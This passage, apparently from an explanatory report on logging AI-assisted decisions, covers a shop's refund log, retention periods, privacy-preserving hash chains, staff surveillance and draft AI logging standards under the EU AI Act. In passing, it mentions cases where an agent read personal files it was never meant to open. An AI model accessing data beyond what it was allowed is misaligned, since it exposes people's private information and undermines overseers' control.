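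**Differences between reviewers.** Bo may override more refunds because he handles overseas orders, where fraud is more common. Assigning requests at random removes that explanation. The shop can also have two people review some of the same requests without knowing each other's decisions, but high agreement proves little. If each approves 95% of requests at random, they will still agree on 90.5%.

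### Storage, privacy and surveillance of staff

Storing the logs is rarely difficult. The shop handles about 99 refunds a day, so at two megabytes per record, including the copy of the screen, a year's log takes up 72 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Large AI companies keep far more, but Anthropic's search suggests that finding the right transcripts is harder for them than keeping them.

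Deciding how long to keep records is harder. India's 180-day period would have covered the Philadelphia tip, which took 72 days to find, but not the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August or later, because even 31 January and 1 August are 182 days apart. Companies that run agents on open systems should probably keep records of at least the agents' actions and permissions for several years.

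Keeping everything for years would harm the people in the records. The refund log contains names, addresses and complaints. If an agent reads personal files it was never meant to open, as in the Indian cases, the transcript may hold a second copy of them, and anyone who breaks into the log can read that copy too. The log therefore needs its own access restrictions and a record of who read what.

Erasing a customer's message from a log entry changes the entry's hash, which breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the message separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the shop can delete the message without breaking the chain. Someone could still recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing, and deleting both together, prevents this.

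Deleting data from a log makes the log less useful to an investigator. If the shop removes the customer's address after a year, it can no longer find out that the agent confused two people who live in the same street.

The fields about reviewers are a form of staff surveillance. Ana's employer can see how long she took over each refund and which documents she didn't open. A manager could easily use this to rank employees by speed, which would reward the quick approvals the log is meant to expose. Cigna's monthly scorecards are a warning, since they counted how many cases its doctors handled and not how accurately they decided them.

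But an employer that never looks at individual records can miss a serious problem. Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely watched the recordings, so the drivers put up with the camera and got no extra safety from it. It would be fairer for the shop to tell reviewers exactly what it records, leave out keystrokes and webcams, and use individual results first to correct workloads and training. Employees should also be able to read their own records. Ana would need hers to show that the summary had left out the photo.

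### Standards for AI logging

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. No international or European standard for AI logs was finished when Adam Leon Smith surveyed the field in June. His *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes two drafts, both relevant to Article 12.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage, when national standards bodies vote on the text but can no longer change its substance. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives the draft's scope as common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, and its May text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national bodies for comment.

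CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring and similar uses begin on 2 December 2027, so companies would have less than six months to adapt, even without further delay. A bank would do better to store the fields now and change their format later than to wait for the final text, because it can't recover information it never recorded.

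According to the same catalogue entry, the international draft includes an information model for log events, which should make it easier for an auditor to compare logs from different vendors. But the draft covers events in AI systems, and a loan officer who approves a refusal without opening the file is not part of the AI system. A log that meets the standard may therefore not show what the bank's officers saw or how long they took. Before buying a system, a bank can check this by asking the vendor for the complete record of one decision that a reviewer got wrong.
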